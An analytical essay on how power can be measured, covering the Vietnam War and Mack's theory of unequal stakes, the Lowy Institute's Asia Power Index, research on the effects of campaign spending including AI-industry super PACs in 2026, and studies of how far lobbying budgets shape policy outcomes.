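In the mid-1960s, the United States had roughly a fifth of the world's capabilities on CINC, and North Vietnam had less than 1%. The United States kept much of its capability out of the war, but its commitment was still very large. American troops in South Vietnam increased from about 23,000 at the end of 1964 to about 536,000 at the end of 1968. American aircraft dropped more than twice the tonnage of bombs on Indochina that they had dropped in all of the Second World War. The last American combat troops left in 1973, and North Vietnam conquered the South two years later.

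Andrew Mack, in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), explained the result by unequal stakes. North Vietnam could not invade the United States, so defeat would not threaten the country's survival, whereas the Vietnamese communists were fighting for the survival of their cause. Mack argued that the imbalance in strength itself produced this imbalance in stakes, because a state that faces no threat of invasion has little reason to commit everything to a war. As the war dragged on, Americans began to ask whether it was worth the casualties and the money. The weaker side could win without defeating the American army if it avoided destruction and kept inflicting losses until political support for the war gave way.

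Each side's losses fit this account. About 58,000 Americans died, or 0.03% of the population. The Vietnamese government later put communist military deaths at 1.1 million, close to 3% of all Vietnamese at the time and about a hundred times the American proportion.

These figures became available only afterwards, however. If the only evidence that a side cared more is that it held out longer, unequal stakes can be used to explain away any result, just as a lack of will can. Mack's version is better because anyone could see in 1965 which country was in danger of conquest. That July, President Johnson sent large forces without calling up the reserves, which also showed at the time how much he was prepared to ask of the public. But Mack's argument is better for identifying a weakness than for predicting who will win, because it gives no way of calculating how long support will last, and large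 powers have won many wars in which their own territory was safe.

Baldwin's answer passes a similar test in the Vietnam War. In 1964 and 1965 George Ball, the American under secretary of state, warned the president that bombing would not break North Vietnam's will and that no one had shown that foreign troops could win a guerrilla war among an uncooperative population. He was arguing before the main escalation that American resources did not suit the war. The escalation came close to an experimental test of his argument. Over the next three years the United States increased its troops more than twentyfold, and the war remained undecided.

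American air power was more effective in Vietnam when the North fought with regular forces. In the spring of 1972, North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks, artillery and regular divisions. These forces needed roads and fuel, which made them far easier to attack from the air than guerrillas, and American bombers helped to stop the offensive. In 1975 the North attacked with regular forces again, but the United States did not bomb them, and the South collapsed within two months.

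The comparison supports Baldwin on the years of guerrilla war, when more of the same resources achieved little. It supports him less on 1975, when the United States still had a resource that had worked three years earlier but no longer had the political will to use it. Baldwin distrusted explanations based on political will, but this one is probably right. The American aim also matters, because Washington wanted a South Vietnamese state that could survive without American troops, and half a million soldiers could protect such a state for a time without making it able to defend itself.

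Baldwin's answer becomes an excuse if an analyst changes the stated aim after the defeat. Someone could say, for example, that the United States had really fought to show its allies that it kept its promises, and then count eight years of fighting as a success. An analyst who had written down the aim in 1965 could not do this. But a forecast tied to such a specific aim applies to only one war, whereas an index like CINC is attractive because it applies to all of them.

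### The Lowy Institute's power gap

States get most of what they want from one another without war, which a record of wars won doesn't capture. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, tries to account for this in its Asia Power Index, which has ranked countries in and around Asia since 2018. *Asia Power Index 2025* (2025) covers 27 countries and territories and measures both resources and influence.

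The Lowy Institute's *What is Power?* explains how its index combines 131 indicators into eight measures. Four cover resources and make up 55% of the total: economic capability and military capability at 17.5% each, and resilience and future resources at 10% each. The future resources measure includes Beckley's formula, applied to GDP forecasts for 2035. The other four cover influence and make up 45%: economic relationships at 15%, and defence networks, diplomatic influence and cultural influence at 10% each. The index places each country on a scale between the worst and best performers, instead of using world shares as CINC does, so a country's score can fall only because the leader has improved.

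The Lowy Institute's "power gap" compares a country's influence with the level that its resources predict. The gap is positive when a country has more influence than expected. The institute's *Asia Power Index 2018* (2018), the first edition, lists Singapore, Australia and South Korea as overperformers. The Annapurna Express' *Asia Power Index* reports that Nepal had a negative gap in 2025, which had grown since the year before. The EurAsian Times' *New Rankings* (2025) quotes the institute's finding that India's power "remains well below the potential of its resources".

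The 2026 edition again ranks India third overall. Business Standard's *India closes gap with China in 2026 Asia Power Index, Lowy report says* (2026) describes "power yield", a measure of how well a country turns resources into regional influence, and notes that India has for years had less influence than its resources would predict. The narrowing "power gap" in CNA (2026) is a different measure, the difference between the total scores of the United States and China. The United States scored 78.9 and led China by 5.3 points, its smallest lead since the index began. It still led in economic and military capability. Its diplomatic influence score fell by six points, which at a weight of 10% lowered its total by 0.6 points.

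The main advantage of scoring influence separately is that it can show a fall of this kind, which would not appear in CINC. But much of what the institute counts as influence consists of further resources, such as embassies, trade links, defence agreements and arms sales. A country with many embassies has more opportunities to persuade other governments, but it may not succeed. The diplomatic score also includes experts' judgements of how effectively leaders pursue their countries' interests. These judgements come closer to measuring outcomes, though experts may credit a leader with results that would have happened anyway.

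The gap also depends on how well other countries turn resources into influence. If every government in Asia became twice as good at this, the expected level of influence would also rise, and the gaps would barely reflect the improvement.

A country can have a negative gap and still get what it wants. According to Business Standard, the institute rated India's leadership lower partly because India played no significant role in the war between the United States and Iran. India may have had little ability to affect the war, or its government may have preferred to stay out. If the government preferred to stay out, India was rated lower for an outcome it wanted.

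## How far does campaign money decide elections?

Elections give researchers far more contests to study than wars do. Americans elect all 435 members of the House of Representatives every two years under similar rules, and federal law requires candidates to disclose what they spend. In recent elections, the candidate who spent the most won roughly nine House races in ten, according to OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks political money. Despite this strong correlation, studies with better designs find that additional spending changes few votes in most general elections, although it changes more where voters know little about the candidates.

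### Why the bigger spender usually wins

The candidate who spends more could win nine races in ten even if campaign spending changed no votes. Suppose the result is certain in 90 of 100 districts, and donors there give $2 million to the future winner and $200,000 to the opponent. In the other ten districts, the two sides spend almost the same amount, and the slightly bigger spender wins five. The bigger spender has then won 95 of the 100 races.

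Real donors behave somewhat like this, because companies and interest groups want good relations with whoever will hold the seat. After the 2026 midterm elections, the Republican lobbyist Sam Geduldig said that "money flows to where the power is perceived to be" (*US midterms*, The Straits Times). *The Financial Incumbency Advantage* (Fouirnaies and Hall, 2014) compared parties that had barely won a seat with parties that had barely lost one. Chance largely decides very close elections, so the two groups should differ in little except who holds the seat. Holding it raised a party's share of contributions at the next election by 20 to 25 percentage points.

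A second selection effect makes money look weaker than it is. A representative who expects an easy win may hardly campaign, while one with a dangerous opponent raises and spends all she can. In the 1970s the political scientist Gary Jacobson found that House incumbents (candidates who already hold the seat) did worse the more they spent. This was probably because the threat of defeat made them spend, not because their advertising drove voters away.

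Parties also send money to races that have become close. CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset* (2026) reports that national Democrats announced their first advertising in that race only in October, as the contest tightened. The money came because Colom's chances had improved, and it may then have improved them further, but his win alone doesn't show whether it did.

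### How researchers get round the problem

In *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending on Election Outcomes in the U.S. House* (1994), the economist Steven Levitt studied elections in which the same two candidates met more than once. Advantages that stay the same in both contests, such as a candidate's likeability or the district's partisan leaning, drop out of the comparison, so Levitt could test whether candidates who spent more the second time also gained votes. He found an effect for challengers about ten times smaller than earlier studies had reported. An extra $100,000, in 1990 prices, added roughly a third of a percentage point to a candidate's vote share, and incumbents' spending also had very little effect.

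Rematches are unusual, however. A challenger who lost by 40 points seldom tries again, and one who does may have seen that the incumbent is in trouble. If donors saw it too, even Levitt's small estimate could be too high.

American television stations broadcast to media markets, which are groups of counties, so a campaign that wants to reach one county has to buy advertising for the whole market. People in two similar counties on either side of a market border can therefore see very different numbers of advertisements, for reasons unrelated to the voters in those counties. Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, used these borders to study the presidential elections of 2004 to 2012. When one party's advertising advantage grew by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between places), its lead in the vote grew by about half a percentage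 point. The total amount of advertising had almost no effect on turnout.

In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) applied the border method and a second method, which follows the same places over time, to elections from 2000 to 2018. They found that advertising had much larger effects in races for lesser offices, such as state treasurer, than in races for president. Spenkuch and Toniatti's evidence suggests that advertising changes which party's supporters turn out, while Sides and colleagues find that it mainly changes people's minds. Persuasion fits the larger effects in lesser races better, since a voter who has never heard of either candidate has less of an opinion to overcome.

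Field experiments avoid the selection effects because researchers randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 such experiments, nine of them new, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. Their best estimate of the effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Contact months before the vote sometimes changed minds, but the change had usually faded by election day. These experiments mostly tested doorstep visits, telephone calls and post, so they don't contradict the television studies. An average near zero is also hard to distinguish from an effect of half a percentage point, which is enough to win a very close race.

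### What happens when the law limits spending

Legal limits change what every candidate in a constituency may spend, and studies of them find larger effects. For *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?*, Fouirnaies (2021) collected data on more than 70,000 candidates for the British House of Commons between 1885 and 2019. Parliament changed the formula for the limits several times, affecting some constituencies and not others, so he could compare the two groups. Where the limit rose, campaigns became more expensive, fewer candidates stood, elections became less competitive, and incumbents' advantage in money and votes grew.

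Brazil's spending limits allow a similar test. A reform capped spending in the 2016 mayoral elections at 70% of the most that any local candidate had spent in the previous election, or at about 100,000 reais if that was higher. The cap therefore rose with past spending only in towns where the 70% figure exceeded about 100,000 reais. If the relationship between past spending and the number of candidates also changes slope at that threshold, the cap is the likely reason, because little else about the towns should change just there. *Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2022) found that stricter caps brought in more candidates, who were less wealthy on average, and made mayors less likely to win re-election.

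These results are compatible with Levitt's. He measured the effect of extra money once two candidates are already running against each other. A spending limit also affects who decides to run, and comparing rematches can't detect this because the same people are on the ballot both times. Campaigns in British constituencies and small Brazilian towns also cost far less than American ones, so each pound or real may have a larger effect.

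### Where an extra dollar goes furthest

Additional campaign spending tends to win fewer and fewer votes, because early advertisements introduce a candidate while later ones mostly reach people who have already made up their minds. In *Freakonomics* (2005), Levitt and Stephen Dubner concluded from rematches that a losing candidate who doubled her spending could expect to gain only about one percentage point. If doubling is worth one point at any level of spending, that point costs $1 million for a candidate who has already spent $1 million and $16 million for one who has already spent $16 million.

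Opponents' spending also tends to cancel out. In Tullock's contest formula, each side's chance of winning stays the same if both double their spending. Two campaigns may therefore spend large sums to little effect, although either would lose ground if it stopped. This is one reason to be careful about claiming that campaign money is wasted. Most of the studies estimate the effect of a little more money when both sides already have plenty, and a candidate who raised nothing might do very badly.

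The timing of campaign spending also matters. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) persuaded Texas governor Rick Perry's 2006 campaign to randomize where and when some of its early television ads ran. The ads raised his support considerably in the week they ran, but most of the gain was gone a week later.

This suggests that money should matter most in primaries, where American parties choose their candidates. Everyone on the ballot belongs to the same party, so voters can't rely on party loyalty, and many of the names are new to them. Kalla and Broockman found signs of persuasion in primaries and ballot-measure votes but not in general elections. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, reports that the AI industry's largest political network put $27.38 million into the 2026 primaries because it thought money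 had more effect there on name recognition and on candidates' approach to AI policy.

Even where money wins votes, it changes the result only if the race is close enough. Spending that shifts the margin by two points toward the trailing candidate would reverse a 50.5 to 49.5 result but not a 70 to 30 one.

### The AI industry's win rates in 2026

The 2026 midterms drew two rival networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light national regulation of AI that overrides state laws. Public First, backed by the AI company Anthropic, wants stricter rules.

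Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 candidates won, according to a Bloomberg count carried by NDTV Profit. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own figures, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time of the count. Its candidate in one of them, Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith of Mississippi, later lost to Colom, so its final total is 41 or 42 wins. On these numbers, Leading the Future won at least 85% of its races and spent about $1.3 million per winner, while Public First won 59% and spent about $6.3 million per winner. These figures alone don't show that Leading the Future was several times as effective.

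Most of the difference probably comes from the races each network chose. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites WIRED's report that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Both networks avoided close contests in the autumn. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal records and independent race ratings that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

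Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, illustrates how much safe seats can raise a win rate. It claimed victory in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) groups the races by competitiveness. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 that were in real doubt. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

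A committee can raise its win rate cheaply by spending in safe seats. White (2026) reports in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* that crypto committees spent around $150,000 in each of 26 seats. A committee that did this in 26 safe seats would win all of them for $3.9 million. If it also spent $64 million on one other race and lost, it could still advertise a win rate of 96%, even though 94% of its money went to the race it lost.

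Leaving out the safe seats lowers the win rate, but the rate still doesn't measure influence. If a group backs ten candidates who each have a 20% chance of winning, and its money raises each chance to 40%, then on average four of them win, two because of the money. A group that backs ten certain winners has a perfect win rate but no effect on who wins. Public First's win rate may be lower partly because it backed weaker candidates, or because its money had little effect. Finding out which would require an estimate of each candidate's chances without the money.

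The national mood also distorts win rates. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side with crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. But about three quarters of the crypto money went to help Republicans, in a year when voters were angry about living costs and an unpopular war and turned against the president's party. In the summer, CNBC reported that candidates backed by Public First had won 10 of 11 races, which was a win rate of 91% at that point.

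Using a win rate to measure influence also assumes that the winner will do what the donor wants. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) noted that Public First had also run advertisements for him, so both networks could claim the victory. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among the biggest beneficiaries of Leading the Future's money, called for federal "guardrails" on AI.

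### New York's 12th district

The most expensive fight between the networks was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, and Leading the Future spent just over $8 million to defeat him. Bores came second with 35% of the vote, behind Micah Lasher with 39%.

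Much of the money on both sides is missing from the comparison in which the losing side had nearly twice as much. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* counts more than $19 million for Bores, including money from other committees that care about AI safety. It also reports that Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, put at least $10 million behind Lasher. Bores's outside supporters had about 70% of the money when compared with Leading the Future alone, and about 51% when Bloomberg's contribution is added to the other side. Neither share includes what the campaigns themselves raised, or accounts for Lasher's endorsements from the state's governor and from the retiring congressman, for whom he had once worked.

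Bores was unlikely to win from the start, although Leading the Future could still claim to have beaten him. Bettors on Kalshi gave him a 10% chance when the group's attacks began in November 2025 and a 31% chance on the day before the vote. Within weeks of the first attack, Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, described it as a boost to Bores's campaign because it made a little-known legislator the industry's chosen enemy. The attack also helped bring in the $19 million. If Leading the Future had stayed out, Bores might have lost by more.

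Without the attacks, Bores might have won, if his supporters had still spent the same amount and the attacks cost him more than the four-point margin. A single race can't settle this. The polls moved towards Bores in the spring, when much of the money on his side arrived, but he was also getting a lot of press coverage. Leading the Future didn't obviously get a friendlier congressman. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, and in his victory speech he promised to take no cues from either company's side.

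### Money that arrives late

Leading the Future's network spent more on the Senate race in South Carolina than on any other competitive general-election race. The Republican senator Darline Graham was defending her seat there, in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. Bloomberg reported spending of more than $4.1 million, while Stan, TechCrunch and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported $4.8 million. The higher figure is probably the better one for the whole effort. TechCrunch attributes it to two committees, Leading the Future's Republican arm, American Mission, and the newer Building the Future. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* attributes all of it to Building the Future, working through two arms. Bloomberg's "more than" is compatible with either account.

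Graham lost, but the money came in the final weeks, when the seat already looked in danger, so her defeat is weak evidence of whether the money worked. Jacobson found the same pattern among incumbents in the 1970s. A researcher who compared Graham with safe Republican senators would find that Graham, who had millions in late AI money, lost and the others won.

Ohio comes closer to a rematch. Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. After he lost, Fairshake said he was leaving the Senate thanks to its efforts. Brown ran for Ohio's other seat in 2026 and won, although the crypto industry spent $64 million against him. The races differed in other ways, however. Brown had a different opponent in 2026, and the national swing, which had hurt him in 2024, now helped him. Levitt's method averages over many rematches because such differences can decide any one of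 them. Still, the two results make Fairshake's 2024 claim look doubtful, since a larger sum failed to beat Brown once the swing favored him.

Totals from 2026 also show how hard it is to say which side had more money. Elon Musk spent $205 million in Texas supporting Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate, who lost. Republicans and their allied super PACs raised more nationally than their Democratic counterparts, but The Straits Times reports that Paxton's opponent, James Talarico, and other Democrats in close Senate races comfortably outspent their rivals' own campaigns. Federal law entitles candidates, but not super PACs, to a station's lowest advertising rate in the weeks before an election, so Talarico's campaign got more airtime per dollar than Musk did.

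### Can money work without changing results?

Defenders of big political spending, and many of its critics, say that election results are the wrong measure of its influence. A large fund may deter people from running, or keep candidates quiet about a subject, without changing who wins any particular race. If the threat works, the fund never has to spend the money. This resembles Korpi's argument about unions, that a strong side may seldom need to fight.

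The model is the crypto committee Fairshake, whose method Sledge describes as building an enormous fund, punishing candidates who favour unwelcome regulation and rewarding friends in both parties. White thinks much of the crypto committees' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. Transformer interprets the attack on Bores as an attempt to send the same warning about AI. The warning wouldn't need to frighten every lawmaker, because most laws need 60 of 100 votes to get through the Senate, so 41 reluctant senators can block a bill.

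The crypto industry's record in Congress gives some support to the idea that fear of campaign spending influences lawmakers. CNA's *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* reports that lawmakers whom the industry helped to elect in 2024 later joined in passing a law favourable to stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the dollar. They could have acted out of fear, but they could equally have agreed with the law, since the industry chose candidates who already liked crypto. The article also reports that in September 2026 the Senate voted against advancing the industry's next major bill because of opposition from Democrats, even though fear of Fairshake, the industry's super PAC, should have been near its peak, with the election weeks away and the group ready to spend.

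The visible evidence mostly goes against the idea that campaign spending deters legislators from regulating AI. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who had designed state AI laws in Colorado and California, ran for Congress in 2026 and won with Public First's help. Leading the Future also lost donor support over its attack on Bores. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and the network's only named Democratic funder said he would not give again. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than pro-AI spending.

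But Rutinel and Wiener are candidates the threat didn't deter. Election results don't show who decided not to run, or who dropped a paragraph about AI from her speeches. Counting only the candidates who spoke up would make deterrence look weak even if it were common.

The British and Brazilian findings both suggest that permitting more spending keeps some people out of the race, though they concern spending by candidates rather than threats from an industry. American studies disagree about whether incumbents' campaign savings deter challengers. Janet Box-Steffensmeier (1996) found that large reserves deterred strong challengers, while Jay Goodliffe (2001) found no such effect after accounting for incumbents' tendency to save more when they expect a serious challenge.

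Campaign money's effect on what candidates dare to say is harder to study. One test would compare state legislators who had supported AI rules before November 2025 and were planning to run for Congress with those who had supported such rules but were not planning to run. If the attack on Bores frightened people, the would-be candidates should have sponsored fewer AI bills afterwards, relative to the others. A rise in both groups would not rule out deterrence, because public anger about AI was growing over the same months and the would-be candidates might have sponsored even more bills if nobody had threatened them.

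## Do lobbying budgets decide who wins on policy?

*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) estimates that American interest groups spend about $2 billion a year on federal lobbying and about $500 million per two-year election cycle on campaign contributions, so lobbying receives about eight times as much over the same period. The largest study of what lobbying achieves found almost no relationship between a side's resources and its success, but other researchers have estimated that lobbying returns several times its cost. Both findings can be right, because a lobbying campaign that hardly changes the odds may still be worth its cost if the policy at stake is valuable enough. Existing law may also already favour the people with the most money.

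### A random sample of lobbying

Earlier research had focused on scandals and well-known bills, which are unusual. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) instead drew a random sample of the issues Washington lobbyists worked on between 1999 and 2002. They picked organisations from federal lobbying reports, giving those that filed more reports a higher chance of selection, then asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. The 98 issues ranged from permanent trade relations with China to payment rules for clinical social workers in nursing homes.

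The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials to find out who else was involved. They grouped everyone who wanted the same result into a "side", whether or not they worked together, which gave 214 sides. For each organisation they collected figures on lobbying spending, campaign contributions, staff, members and assets, and counted the recently departed officials who lobbied for it. They followed every issue for four years and recorded whether each side got all, some or none of what it wanted.

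After two years, policy was unchanged on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years, it was still unchanged on 58, but had changed modestly on 13 and significantly on 27.

### What the money predicted

Among single organisations, no resource had a correlation with success above 0.08, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Adding up the resources of everyone on a side made little difference. The highest correlation for any kind of money was then 0.13, which, when squared, gives the share of the variation in success that it accounts for, less than 2%. The best predictor in these comparisons was the number of committee leaders and department heads on a side, with a correlation of 0.18, which accounts for about 3%.

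A simpler test is how often the side with more of a resource won. Baumgartner (2008), in *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*, gives these results:

| Resource | Issues compared | Side with more of it won (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| High-level government allies | 23 | 78 |
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 35 | 63 |
| Mid-level government allies | 48 | 60 |
| Business assets, sales and staff | 34 | 53 |
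| Lobbying spending | 58 | 52 |
| Campaign contributions | 58 | 50 |
| Members | 58 | 50 |

High-level allies, meaning the White House and the party leaders in Congress, look much more useful than money. But the 78% figure is based on only 23 issues, and the 2007 paper by Leech and colleagues reported 45% for the same resource. The figure evidently depends on how researchers classify the cases.

Officials may also join the sides that are already likely to win. Mahoney and Baumgartner (2014), in *Partners in Advocacy*, argue that officials have little time and prefer to lead campaigns they expect to succeed, so they look for sides with large combined resources and the backing of other prominent officials. This selection effect exaggerates how much an official's support helps. Money could also work indirectly. If a coalition's wealth attracts a party leader who then gets the bill passed, the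 win counts as the leader's effect in this kind of comparison.

Presidents probably have a large effect of their own. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that defenders of existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years when the administration wasn't pushing for change, and a 29% chance when it was. In one case, drug companies had more resources than the groups that wanted to allow cheap generic AIDS drugs for Africa. Congress dropped the proposal from a trade bill, but President Clinton put it into effect by executive order.

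### Why the richer side doesn't win more often

An organisation's own budget is a poor predictor of whether it wins, partly because rich and poor groups often work on the same side. Mahoney and Baumgartner describe the fight over a Patients' Bill of Rights, where the bill's opponents reported $41 million in lobbying and its supporters $20 million. The biggest spender, the American Medical Association, reported $9 million and lost because it supported the bill, while the Associated General Contractors of America reported $80,000 and was on the winning side. The side with more money won, but a researcher who compared only these two organisations would conclude that spending more reduced a group's chances.

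Large imbalances between sides are also rare, because an issue that unites business tends to bring out unions, consumer groups and environmentalists too. Baumgartner and colleagues found such imbalances on only 19 of 98 issues. Defenders of existing policy had the advantage on seven of these and kept the policy on six. Challengers had it on the other twelve, and policy changed on five, or 42%, which is almost exactly the rate across all 98 issues. A large advantage therefore seems to have helped defenders more than challengers.

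Even a rich side with no opponents can fail, because Congress has little time. In 1999 telephone companies began a campaign against a 3% federal tax on phone bills, which Congress had introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups supported them, including consumer organisations, and nobody organised against them. The House passed the repeal with only two votes against. But Senate leaders had other priorities, and a last attempt to attach the repeal to a spending bill failed when the president vetoed the bill for other reasons. By the next Congress the budget surplus had gone, and the repeal no longer had a chance of passing.

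The way the researchers measured money may also have weakened the correlations. Lobbying reports give an organisation's total spending over six months, not what it spent on a particular issue. A company that spends $1 million on twenty issues looks ten times as strong as a group that spends $100,000 on one, although the company may be spending only $50,000 on that issue. The study therefore measured the resources each side held rather than x, the amount each side committed in Tullock's contest formula.

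Relative resources had a noticeable effect once the researchers controlled for officials and other influences. A challenger at the 80th percentile of resource advantage had a 32% chance of changing policy within two years, compared with 17% for one at the 20th percentile. For defenders, the corresponding chances of success were 94% and 76%. These differences are larger than the near-zero correlations would suggest. Over four years, however, the effect weakened for defenders and disappeared for challengers.

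Some practitioners doubt that the sides are evenly matched. In AlterNet's *In-Depth Study Shows that the Primary Effect of Lobbyists Is to Block* (2010), Craig Holman, a lobbyist for the consumer group Public Citizen, estimated that big corporations got what they wanted 20% of the time and his own organisation 5%. His figures were impressions, and a group that asks for more ambitious reforms would fail more often whatever its budget. The political scientist Lee Drutman, writing for PPI, a Washington think tank, objected that a 40% chance of change is very high in a city where it is hard to get anything done. The chance is probably that high partly because lobbyists avoid hopeless causes.

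### Existing policy stores past power

The study's most important limit, which Baumgartner and his colleagues pointed out themselves, is that lobbyists usually try to change or protect laws that already reflect earlier contests. If the wealthy won those contests, they may now need only to prevent change. "If they really wanted something, they probably already have it," Baumgartner told AlterNet.

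He set out the argument in his 2008 lecture with a deliberately simple model:

policy = power + E

Here E stands for chance events. A change in policy therefore equals a change in power plus chance. Over four years the balance of power hardly moves, so nearly all policy changes come from chance, and a count of resources shouldn't predict who wins them.

Suppose we score student loan policy from 0, the best result for students, to 100, the best result for banks. If banks are much more powerful, policy may settle around 90, with events pushing it to 88 in one Congress and 92 in another. Policy never comes near 50, but because banks lose half of these fights, a study of attempted changes would find them no stronger than the students.

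In one of the book's examples, banks made student loans and collected fees while the federal government guaranteed repayment. Students paid more than they would have by borrowing from the government directly, and the banks took no risk. The banks needed no new policy to keep this arrangement. It lasted until 2010, when Congress ended new loans of this kind after President Obama took up the cause.

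An indicator built on wins and losses can't show whether money shaped policy before the contests it counts. We'd expect a 50% success rate if money had no influence, but also if money had already shaped the policy that everyone was fighting over. We can't tell from the 98 issues which is true. To find out, researchers would have to compare policy across countries or over several decades, and judge what it would have been if the wealthy had had less money.

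Not every existing policy favours the rich. The telephone tax survived for a century although some of the country's largest companies wanted it repealed. Old laws can also preserve gains made by groups that have since weakened, such as pension rights won by unions that have lost most of their members. Existing policy therefore reflects many kinds of past power, as well as a good deal of neglect.

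A study of lobbying also leaves out issues that nobody lobbies on. Holman said that Public Citizen wanted to pursue single-payer health care but didn't because it expected to fail. Companies and business, trade and professional associations appeared nearly 600 times as major participants in the 98 issues, and unions only 77 times. The issues bore little resemblance to what the public told pollsters were the country's most important problems. Crime and the economy made up a much larger share of the public's concerns than of lobbyists' work.

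In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues return to the same issues to ask whether the winners are still winning and whether business has gained on citizen groups. The abstract does not report the answers. A twenty-year period tests the argument better than a four-year one because it gives the balance of power time to change.

### Whose preferences become law?

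*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is much less reassuring. It found that affluent people's preferences and interest groups' positions both predicted national policy, while the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect when all three were considered together. Gilens and Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes and checked whether each change happened within four years. For each question, they estimated support among average citizens (people with middle incomes) and affluent people (those at the 90th percentile of income), and scored the balance of powerful interest groups for and against the change. The government made about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four in five supported.

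Gilens and Page drew many of their interest groups from *Fortune* magazine's "Power 25" list of leading lobbies. Baumgartner and colleagues used the same list and found that having more of these groups on a side made no difference to its success. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Gilens and Page subtracted the groups on one side from those on the other, whereas Baumgartner's team counted a side's listed allies without subtracting its listed opponents, and listed groups opposed each other on 17 of the 98 issues. Gilens and Page also studied only questions prominent enough for pollsters to ask about.

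Critics have focused on how often the affluent and the middle class agree. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of both groups took the same position on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they differed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that the original method could miss average citizens' influence. He also noted that the full model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

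However, frequent agreement between average and richer citizens doesn't show that average citizens have influence. An average citizen who gets what she wants only because richer people want it too is lucky in Barry's sense but not decisive. The 53 to 47 split also treats a narrow disagreement, where 51% of one group and 49% of the other favour a change, the same as a wide one. The critics have shown that the evidence for near-total control by the affluent is weak, but not that the two groups have equal influence.

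The study is at best indirect evidence about lobbying budgets. An income at the 90th percentile doesn't pay for a lobbyist, and many officials are affluent and may share the views of people like them. The study also measures only whether proposed changes are adopted, so it too misses advantages that existing policy already contains.

### Small odds and large prizes

Economists have treated lobbying as an investment. In 2004 Congress temporarily let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009) calculated that firms that lobbied for this tax holiday spent about $283 million and saved about $62.5 billion, a return of roughly $220 for every dollar, or 22,000%.

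The calculation assumes that Congress would certainly have refused the tax cut without lobbying. If lobbying instead raised the chance of passage by 10 percentage points, the expected saving was $6.25 billion, or about $22 per dollar spent. Researchers also chose to study the tax holiday after the companies had won. Multinationals campaigned unsuccessfully for a second one in 2011, and a fair estimate of returns has to include such failures. Even so, the tax cut was so large that the lobbying would have paid for itself by raising the chance of passage by only half a percentage point.

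*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Karam Kang, 2016) covers failures as well as successes. Kang studied energy proposals in the 2007–2008 Congress and estimated how spending for and against each one affected its chance of becoming law. The effect was very small, but the average return on lobbying was more than 130%.

Lobbying can be profitable even when its effect on policy is too small for a study to detect. Suppose a proposal is worth $500 million to an industry and has a 10% chance of passing. The industry spends $1 million on lobbying, which raises the chance to 10.5%. That extra half a percentage point is worth $2.5 million on average, so the industry gains $1.5 million after paying its lobbyists, a return of 150%. Across 1,000 such proposals, though, Congress would be expected to pass 105 instead of 100. In a sample of 98, the expected difference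 would be about half a proposal, which no study could distinguish from chance.

This largely reconciles the high returns with the low correlations in the 98-issue study. The returns may even be high partly because policy resists change. A tax break worth $50 million a year is worth $500 million if it lasts ten years, and Baumgartner and colleagues show that existing policies are hard to remove. Small advantages in many contests could therefore add up to a large effect on the law as a whole.

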